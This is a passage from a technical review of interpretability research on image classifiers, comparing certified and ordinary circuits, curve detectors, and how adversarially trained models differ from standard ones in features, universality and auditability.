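Larger perturbations brought more of the network into the circuit. On handwritten digits, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 neurons at a perturbation limit of 0.005 to 28.8 at a limit of 0.05, in a network with 34 neurons across three layers. The ordinary circuits stayed at about 12.6 neurons. The certified circuits contained nearly all of the ordinary ones, so they mostly added neurons instead of replacing them. Some of the additions may reflect the limits of the verifier, because larger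 sets of images are harder to check and each query is allowed only 45 seconds. But none of the ordinary circuits held at the largest perturbation limit, so they must have lacked something the network used.

Hadad and colleagues examined one of the added parts, a first-layer filter found only in the certified circuit. In a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, much of the perturbation lay below the bird's outline. The three first-layer filters shared by the ordinary and certified circuits had negative or near-zero outputs in that region, while the added filter's output was strongly positive. They suggest that this filter may help to stabilise the signal there.

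The example is only suggestive, as the paper acknowledges. The perturbation changes each input value by at most 0.015, so a first-layer filter's output mostly reflects the clean image. The filter might respond just as strongly to the same region without the perturbation. Subtracting the filter's output on the clean image from its output on the perturbed image would show how it responds to the perturbation.

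The guarantee also concerns the circuit's agreement with the network, not its accuracy, so when a perturbation fools the network, a faithful circuit has to reproduce the drop in the correct class's score. A part that is in the certified circuit but not the ordinary one could transmit the attack, which would leave the ordinary circuit more robust than the network, or counteract it, which would leave the ordinary circuit less robust. Measuring the accuracy of the ordinary circuit and the network under the same attack would distinguish these cases.

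### Certificates against changes to the examples

*Certified Circuits* by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) uses "certified" in a different sense. Its guarantee covers changes to the set of photographs used to find a circuit, not changes to the pixels of a photograph the circuit classifies. If swapping a few crocodile pictures changes the "crocodile" circuit, the circuit may reflect the choice of pictures more than how the network recognises crocodiles.

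To prevent this, they run a circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the photographs. In their standard setting for images, each photograph has a 60% chance of being left out, and a neuron enters the circuit only if more than 95% of the subsets select it. The number of photographs that someone could then add, remove or replace without changing the decision about that neuron is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

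where τ is the required share of subsets and p is the chance of leaving out a photograph. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. It holds with 99.9% confidence.

Replacing one photograph with an adversarial version of itself would count as a single change, and the circuit would still contain the same neurons. But the guarantee doesn't cover how those neurons respond to the adversarial image. It also wouldn't exclude non-robust features from the circuit. If a faint pattern appears in nearly every crocodile photograph, the neurons that respond to it could be selected using almost any subset of the photographs.

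Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on several harder sets, including images with noise, blur and other corruptions, but ran no adversarial attacks. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits from a ResNet-101 reached 95% accuracy with about a third of the neurons, compared with 78% for the full network. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the circuits reached 94%, compared with 7% for the full network.

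The test gave each circuit only pictures of its own class, so these scores don't show that the circuits are better classifiers than the network. A circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing the neurons that support other classes makes the correct label more likely. A fair test of robustness would give the same circuit pictures from every class.

### Curve detectors spread across neurons

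Studies of single neurons can also miss features unrelated to adversarial perturbations. For example, Gorton found curve detectors in InceptionV1 that the original study had missed, probably because of superposition.

The same thing happened outside the curve family. The original team could not categorise neuron 44 in the second layer. Gorton's autoencoder split it into several features, including brightness gradients at different orientations and contrasts between colours. It also split a layer 3b neuron that prefers boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-boundary detector. An undescribed part of the network can therefore contain familiar patterns combined in a new way, so finding such a part is not evidence of a non-robust feature.

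The new curve features could help explain why the old curve neurons are fragile. If a neuron takes part in several overlapping features, a small change in one could disturb the neuron's activation even though the curve hasn't changed. Gorton plotted how neurons and features respond to drawn curves, but did not compare their fragility. If the features responded smoothly to the same tiny changes, interference between features would be a good explanation for the wisps. If they were just as erratic, the problem would more likely lie in the curve features themselves or in the layers before them.

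Gorton and Lewis later found that more autoencoder features were active on attacked images than on clean ones, but this count does not show whether the attack changed the curve features.

### Running a classifier on its described circuits alone

A more decisive experiment would remove everything that researchers haven't described and see what the remaining classifier can do. It would need two stages, because the gap could lie in overlooked neurons or in overlooked influences on familiar ones:

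1. Replace every undescribed neuron's activations with their average over ordinary photographs.
2. Remove the unexplained weights between the neurons that remain.

After each stage, the researchers would measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy. They would have to design new attacks against the reduced network, since it might resist the old ones merely because it had changed. Each view predicts a different result once both stages are complete, except for two that overlap:

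| View | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The circuits leave out important non-robust features | Falls | Rises |
| The circuits capture nearly all of the computation | Barely changes | Barely changes |
| The described features respond to small, fragile fragments | Barely changes | Barely changes |
| The described features are brittle because they interfere | Barely changes | Rises |

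The middle two views lead to the same prediction because they share an account of what the network computes. A circuit can be fragile because it captures that computation. The first and last views both imply a gain in robustness, but only the first implies that the network would also lose something useful on ordinary photographs.

The first prediction is clearest in the artificial task with one robust input and 10,000 weak ones, where removing the weak inputs slightly lowers the classifier's clean accuracy and makes it robust. Real results would be less clear, because deleting thousands of neurons damages a network even if they carry no non-robust features. The researchers would need to compare this deletion with deleting the same number of neurons at random. They should also choose a perturbation small enough for the full network to keep some accuracy, since accuracy that is already zero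 can't fall further.

Existing work covers parts of this experiment. The hand-written copy in *Curve Circuits* leaves out everything unexplained, but it covers only one family of neurons and was compared with the original on drawn curves instead of adversarially perturbed photographs. Hadad and colleagues test circuits under perturbation, but only in small networks, and they don't describe what the circuits' parts detect.

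Work on larger models has concentrated on ordinary accuracy and visible attacks. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched a vision transformer for the connections that support each ImageNet class. The circuits they found classified photographs of their own class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections. The other connections still carried activations from the same photograph with the main object painted out, so the circuits did not run entirely alone. Circuits found for the same class from different photographs shared only some of their connections, so a class may not have a single circuit.

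Żukowska and colleagues also traced attacks that place a misleading word in the picture. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they found the connections that responded to the word and suppressed its effect on them. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not give this protection. This shows that researchers can find and weaken the connections through which an attack affects a large model, although a printed word is much easier to see than a small change in pixel values.

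The full experiment on InceptionV1 would require a list of described neurons from the pixels to the label, and no such list exists. A version limited to the early layers is more realistic, since Olah estimated that the team understood about 80% of the neurons there. Researchers could remove the other 20% and leave the later layers intact. Those layers would still contain undescribed neurons, but any signal reaching them would first have to pass through described ones.

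## Whether to study adversarially trained models instead

A full list of described neurons might be easier to compile for an adversarially trained model. If adversarial training removes the patterns people can't recognise, an account of the model's circuits in terms of curves, fur and dog heads could come closer to covering everything the model does. Some AI safety researchers already recommend adversarial training to make networks easier to interpret. The drawback is that the account would describe the robust model rather than the standard classifier in question.

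### Pictures from robust models

The best-known evidence for the proposal is visual. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared standard versions of ResNet-50 with robust versions trained against perturbations with an L2 limit of 3. In one experiment, they adjusted a source photograph until its last-layer activations were close to those of a target photograph. Ilyas and colleagues had done this to build training sets, but Engstrom and colleagues wanted to see what the resulting image looks like to a person.

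With the standard model, the resulting image often still looked like the source, even though its activations nearly matched the target's. With the robust model, the image looked like the target, whatever the source. This was also true for photographs of classes the model had never seen in training, so its activations must encode more than the classes it had learned.

They then repeated the search while keeping the result within a set distance of the source. A small change to the image brought the standard model's activations close to the target's, but the robust model's did not come close until the permitted change was much larger than 3. Adversarial training only penalises the effects of changes up to its limit, so the robust model resisted larger changes than it was trained to resist. Even a large change could have produced a strong but meaningless pattern, so it is also a real finding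 about these networks that the search ended in something like the target.

Another experiment applied feature visualization to neurons in the last layer, with no blurring, random shifts or frequency penalty. The standard model's images mostly looked meaningless or resembled the starting image. The robust model's images showed recognisable patterns, and a given neuron produced the same pattern whether the search started from noise or from different photographs. The test photographs that activated the neuron most also contained the pattern. When the researchers stopped the search early, it added the pattern but left the rest of the photograph intact, for example by giving an animal stripes.

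Features of an adversarially trained model can be visualized without constraints on the picture, which removes the worry that those constraints hid a fine pattern in the published circuits. However, the preference for images that make sense to people is then built into the model's training instead. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a human prior on what the model learns. The picture is therefore a more direct guide to the model, but the prior has already changed that model.

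The comparison also concerns the last layer, where visualization of standard models works worst. Engstrom and colleagues note that even Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found few meaningful ideas in GoogLeNet's last-layer neurons. The curve detectors are in much earlier layers and already have clear visualizations, so adversarial training has less room to improve them.

The effect extends beyond ResNet-50. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2022) reports that a generator trained to rebuild images from a classifier's activations does substantially better with robust classifiers, including versions of AlexNet and VGG-16. But a model can yield readable images and still contain some non-robust computation. The robust ImageNet model of Engstrom and colleagues classified 57.9% of clean images correctly and 35.2% of attacked ones, so perturbations within its training limit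 still reduced its correct answers by about two-fifths.

### A test of human understanding

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people learn anything from such pictures. Each participant saw two photographs, one that strongly excited a chosen neuron and one that strongly inhibited it, and had to pick the one that excited it. They were also shown nine reference images that excited the neuron and nine that inhibited it. The references were photographs for some participants and feature visualizations for others. Guessing would give the right answer 50% of the time.

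The study covered nine models, including a standard ResNet-50, a robust ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. The researchers drew 84 neurons at random from each model, and 30 people judged each neuron. They recruited crowd workers until at least 63 had passed the quality checks for each model and condition. Each of those workers completed 40 scored trials.

With feature visualizations as references, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did better on it than on any other model tested this way except GoogLeNet. With photographs, the advantage largely disappeared. People scored about 80% on all nine models, and few of the differences between models were statistically significant. Even for the robust model, photographs were far more helpful than visualizations.

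Adversarial training therefore improved visualizations, the less useful of the two aids. The researchers chose their sample to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so they may have missed a small benefit with photographs. The exception was GoogLeNet, which is another name for InceptionV1. On this test, a researcher who switched from it to the robust ResNet-50 would gain no clear advantage even with visualizations. One reason may be that engineers had tuned the visualization method mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two important settings for each neuron but otherwise kept the method as it was.

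The task was also as easy as the researchers could make it, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the neuron's range. For the standard ResNet-50 and a version trained on image captions, they also ran a harder task using photographs with less extreme activations. Even slightly less extreme photographs lowered scores sharply when the references were photographs, and brought scores close to chance when the references were visualizations. They did not run the harder task for the robust model, so it is unknown whether people understand its moderate activations any better.

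A more basic limitation is that participants can pass the test with an incomplete description of a neuron. If a neuron responds to both fur and a faint texture, participants who notice only the fur will still pick the right photograph. The main argument for studying robust models is that descriptions of them would leave less out, but a standard and a robust model could both score 80% even if their descriptions differed greatly in completeness. One could test completeness with pairs of photographs that look the same but differ by a small perturbation that excites the neuron. People should do little better than chance on such pairs. If the robust model's neurons were as stable as its answers, it would be hard to find small perturbations that excite them strongly.

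### How far results carry over between models

Robust models would be more attractive to study if they all worked in much the same way. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) reported in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* that networks with different architectures become more alike as their robustness increases.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the usual score for similarity between networks, runs from 0 to 1 and compares how two networks' activations vary over the same images. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of a network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Ears and tails usually appear together, so the two networks look similar although they use different features. To tell the networks apart, one can adjust a photograph of a toucan until the tail network responds as it does to a cat. The result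 should be a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear network should not respond to the tail.

Nine standard architectures had an average similarity of 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but a much lower similarity on images rebuilt from one network's activations. Making a network more robust raised its similarity to every other architecture, however robust the other network was. Jones proposes a "modified universality hypothesis", in which different architectures learn similar features if training constrains them enough, and suggests that we could learn something about every other network by studying one robust network.

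Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, independently developed nearly the same measure. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 photographs from one ResNet-18's activations, starting from random noise, and gave them to a second ResNet-18. They then compared the second network's activations on the rebuilt images with its activations on the originals, and checked how often the two networks gave a rebuilt image the same label:

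| Images rebuilt from | Second network | Similarity | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Another standard model | 0.56–0.61 | 35–52% |
| Robust model | Another robust model | 0.93–0.94 | 89–90% |
| Robust model | Standard model | 0.51 | 56% |
| Standard model | Robust model | 0.41 | 14% |

The difference between the last two rows favours studying robust models. A standard model agreed with the robust one on more than half of the images rebuilt from the robust model. On images rebuilt from the standard model, agreement was only 14%, where guessing would give about 10%. Standard models seem to represent much of what robust models do, while robust models leave out much of what standard models represent. Jones and colleagues found a similar asymmetric overlap across many architectures, and describe the two kinds of representation as highly entangled. Findings about a robust model's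 features may therefore partly apply to standard models.

The agreement between robust models nearly disappears on images built to expose their differences. Nanda and colleagues also rebuilt images so that the first network's activations matched those for the original image while the second network's moved as far from them as possible. Similarity then fell below 0.1 for every combination, including two robust models. An explanation of one robust model might therefore describe another well on typical images but fail on images like these.

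Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the universality claim more broadly. They added three other similarity measures to CKA, used CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet as well as ImageNet itself, and compared the models' predictions as well as their activations. Part of the original claim held up:

| What they compared | Result as robustness increases |
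|---|---|
| Activations on ordinary ImageNet photographs | More similar on all four measures |
| Activations on ordinary photographs from the two other datasets | No consistent trend |
| Activations on rebuilt images | More similar on all three datasets |
| Predictions on rebuilt images | More similar |
| Predictions on ordinary photographs | Less similar |

The drop in agreement on ordinary photographs is the most surprising result, but lower accuracy probably explains some of it. If two models each had 76% accuracy and made independent errors, both would be right on 58% of images. With 58% accuracy each, both would be right on only about a third. Real models' errors aren't independent, and accuracy can't be the whole explanation. When Klabunde and colleagues kept the robust models' activations and trained only a new final layer, most pairs agreed more than the original models did, although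 they were less accurate. Much of the disagreement therefore arises in the final layer, which turns similar activations into class scores.

All these comparisons use activations near the end of the network, where agreement may be easiest to find. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, joined the front of one ResNet-18 to the back of another with a trainable linear layer. Near the output, they could join even networks trained on different tasks. They suggest that activations there are already clustered by class, and that these clusters are easy to match whatever features produced them. Similar activations near the output are therefore weak evidence that two networks share a curve circuit.

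Their results for earlier layers are more encouraging. They could join two robust networks at any depth using a linear layer, with little loss of clean or robust accuracy, provided that they trained the linear layer adversarially too. But they tested this on only a few networks, and a linear layer can match two networks' activations even if the networks compute them differently.

### What robust training leaves in and adds

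The proposal assumes that adversarial training removes non-robust features. Elimadi found that this happened in a toy model with widely separated strong and weak features. An experiment by Balogh and Jelasity suggests that the removal is less complete in a real classifier. They inserted a linear layer into a robust network and trained only that layer for clean accuracy. Clean accuracy rose at almost every insertion depth, and much of the robustness disappeared when the layer was inserted in the earlier part of the network.

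A linear layer can only recombine the activations it receives, so the frozen layers must still have passed on fragile patterns that help with classification. The rest of the robust network had apparently given them less weight. A complete account of the network's early circuits would have to include those patterns, even though they have less effect on its outputs. This somewhat weakens the main reason for switching models.

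Adversarial training also does little to stop a model from using a pattern that the training attacks could not disturb. An L-infinity attack that shifts every value of a 224-by-224 image by four brightness steps has an L2 size of about 6, twice the limit that Engstrom and colleagues used. Their models could therefore still use a pattern that is spread over the whole image and too faint for people to see.

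Adversarial training can add mechanisms too. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network they had trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters act as thresholds and output zero unless a pixel is bright enough. With a threshold of 0.5 and a perturbation limit of 0.3, for instance, an attacker can't activate a filter by brightening a pixel that starts below 0.2.

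This is easy to understand, but it explains a defence against one kind of attack on nearly black-and-white images, and would reveal little about how a standard network recognises digits. Understanding the parts was also not enough to reproduce the defence. When Mądry and colleagues built the same tricks into a network by hand, without adversarial training, an attack fooled it on every test image.

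Larger models show related changes. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared the 3-by-3 filters of 71 robust models with those of standard models with the same architectures. The filters differed most in the deepest layers and in the first layer, where robust models consistently form filters that can partly remove perturbations. A circuit traced back to the pixels would pass through this altered first layer. The robust models' filters were also closer to orthogonal, which might reduce interference, but they were less sparse, so a researcher could have more weights to explain.

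*Concept-Monitor* (2023) automatically labelled the neurons of two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, one with adversarial training and one without. The robust network kept relying on colours, while the standard one moved on to higher-level concepts. The standard network's second-to-last layer had 15 neurons that detected dogs, 11 that detected cars and 10 that detected cats. The robust network developed few such neurons.

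This goes against the expectation that robust models keep the recognisable features and lose the rest. It may partly reflect the labelling method, which matches individual neurons to named concepts and could miss a "dog" direction spread over several neurons. It might also be specific to small networks. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase the effective number of features when a network has room for them, so a robust model needn't be simpler.

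### Comparing circuits in matched models

These studies compare activations, filters and neurons. No published study seems to have traced the same circuit in both a standard image classifier and an otherwise similar robust one, so it is unknown whether curve detectors persist in robust models. Some probably do, because a bold arc is hard to erase with a small perturbation. But a robust network might build its curve detectors from different early neurons, or spread them over more directions.

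The closest comparison is in a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text, one with adversarial attacks on its word embeddings and one without. Both kept over 99% accuracy on a simple task. For example, the model should prefer "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

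To find a circuit, the method ranks all 32,491 connections by their estimated importance. It keeps the top k as they are on the original sentence and gives the others the values they take when the names are swapped. The share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers is

F(k) = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_original − Y_swapped)

where Y is the model's preference for the correct name. The numbers of connections needed were:

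| Behaviour recovered | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Robust training shows no benefit at 85% recovery. At 95%, the circuit contains about half of all connections in the standard model and about 6% in the robust model. At high recovery, robust training also gave circuits two to eight times smaller in the other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and in a pair trained on different text.

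This pattern fits the idea that standard models spread the last part of their behaviour over many weak connections, like the small weights in the curve circuit. It is the best evidence so far that a nearly complete account of a robust model could be much shorter than one of a standard model. But the result comes from one task in a small language model, and the method tried only certain circuit sizes, so the ratios are approximate. Nobody has described what the 2,000 connections do, and people may still be unable to understand a smaller circuit.

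The same design would suit InceptionV1. Researchers could continue training two copies of the published network, one with adversarial attacks and one without. Most neurons would probably keep their places and roles, so the drawn-curve tests from *Curve Detectors* could be run on both copies. Gorton has already used drawn curves to test sparse autoencoder features, and that method would help if the robust copy represented curves in directions instead of single neurons. If the robust copy responded more smoothly to nearly identical drawings, that would show that a network can detect curves without the fragility of the original neurons. If the small weights also shrank and clean accuracy didn't drop, they probably weren't necessary for ordinary photographs.

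### Choosing a model for the purpose

Robust models are a good place to start developing interpretability methods. Their visualizations need fewer constraints, and in Elimadi's language-model experiment, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust version's activations slightly more accurately than the standard version's. But success on a robust model doesn't show that a method is complete, because a method that silently drops non-robust features would look better on a model that relies on them less. Developers should also test the method on a matched standard model, where that failure would matter more.

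Researchers who want to know what image classifiers can compute need both standard and robust models. Robust models are useful for finding mechanisms that recur across architectures, though Klabunde and colleagues caution that only some parts of a network are likely to be universal. A standard model is better for finding predictive patterns that people can't see. The robust version can then serve as a control, because a direction that helps the standard model and has no counterpart in the robust one is a natural candidate for a non-robust feature.

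Researchers can also vary the size of the training perturbation. Klabunde and colleagues used ImageNet models with L2 limits from 0 to 3, and looking for curve circuits at each limit could show what changes first. Models with small limits may be especially informative, since Springer and colleagues found that attacks on slightly robust models transferred well to standard ones.

Auditing a deployed model requires studying that model. In the artificial task with one robust input and 10,000 weak ones, the weak inputs decide nearly every answer of the standard classifier, and a perfect account of the robust classifier would leave them out. If a medical classifier makes a mistake because of a faint pattern from the scanner, studying a robust classifier that ignores the pattern can't explain the mistake.

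A robust model can still help an auditor find where a deployed standard model fails. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used a robust ResNet-50 to describe ImageNet photographs, then looked for descriptions that predicted a standard ResNet-50's errors. The standard model misclassified 31% of purse photographs, but 42% of those that only weakly activated the robust model's "buckle" neuron. This group contained 64% of the standard model's errors on purses.

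Using a robust model's features to describe a standard model's errors can help an engineer see that they should collect more pictures of purses without buckles. It doesn't establish that the standard model has a buckle detector, and Singla and colleagues warn that the robust model's features may be properties of the data that the standard model doesn't represent. The method would also miss any error caused by a pattern that the robust model ignores.

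An auditor who wants a circuit that stays accurate under small perturbations can look for one in the deployed model, as Hadad and colleagues do, although their proofs so far cover only small networks. The other option is to deploy the robust model and audit that. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, switching to the robust model would have lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 57.9%. More recent robust models lose much less accuracy, so this option is realistic when being able to explain the model matters more than several points of accuracy.
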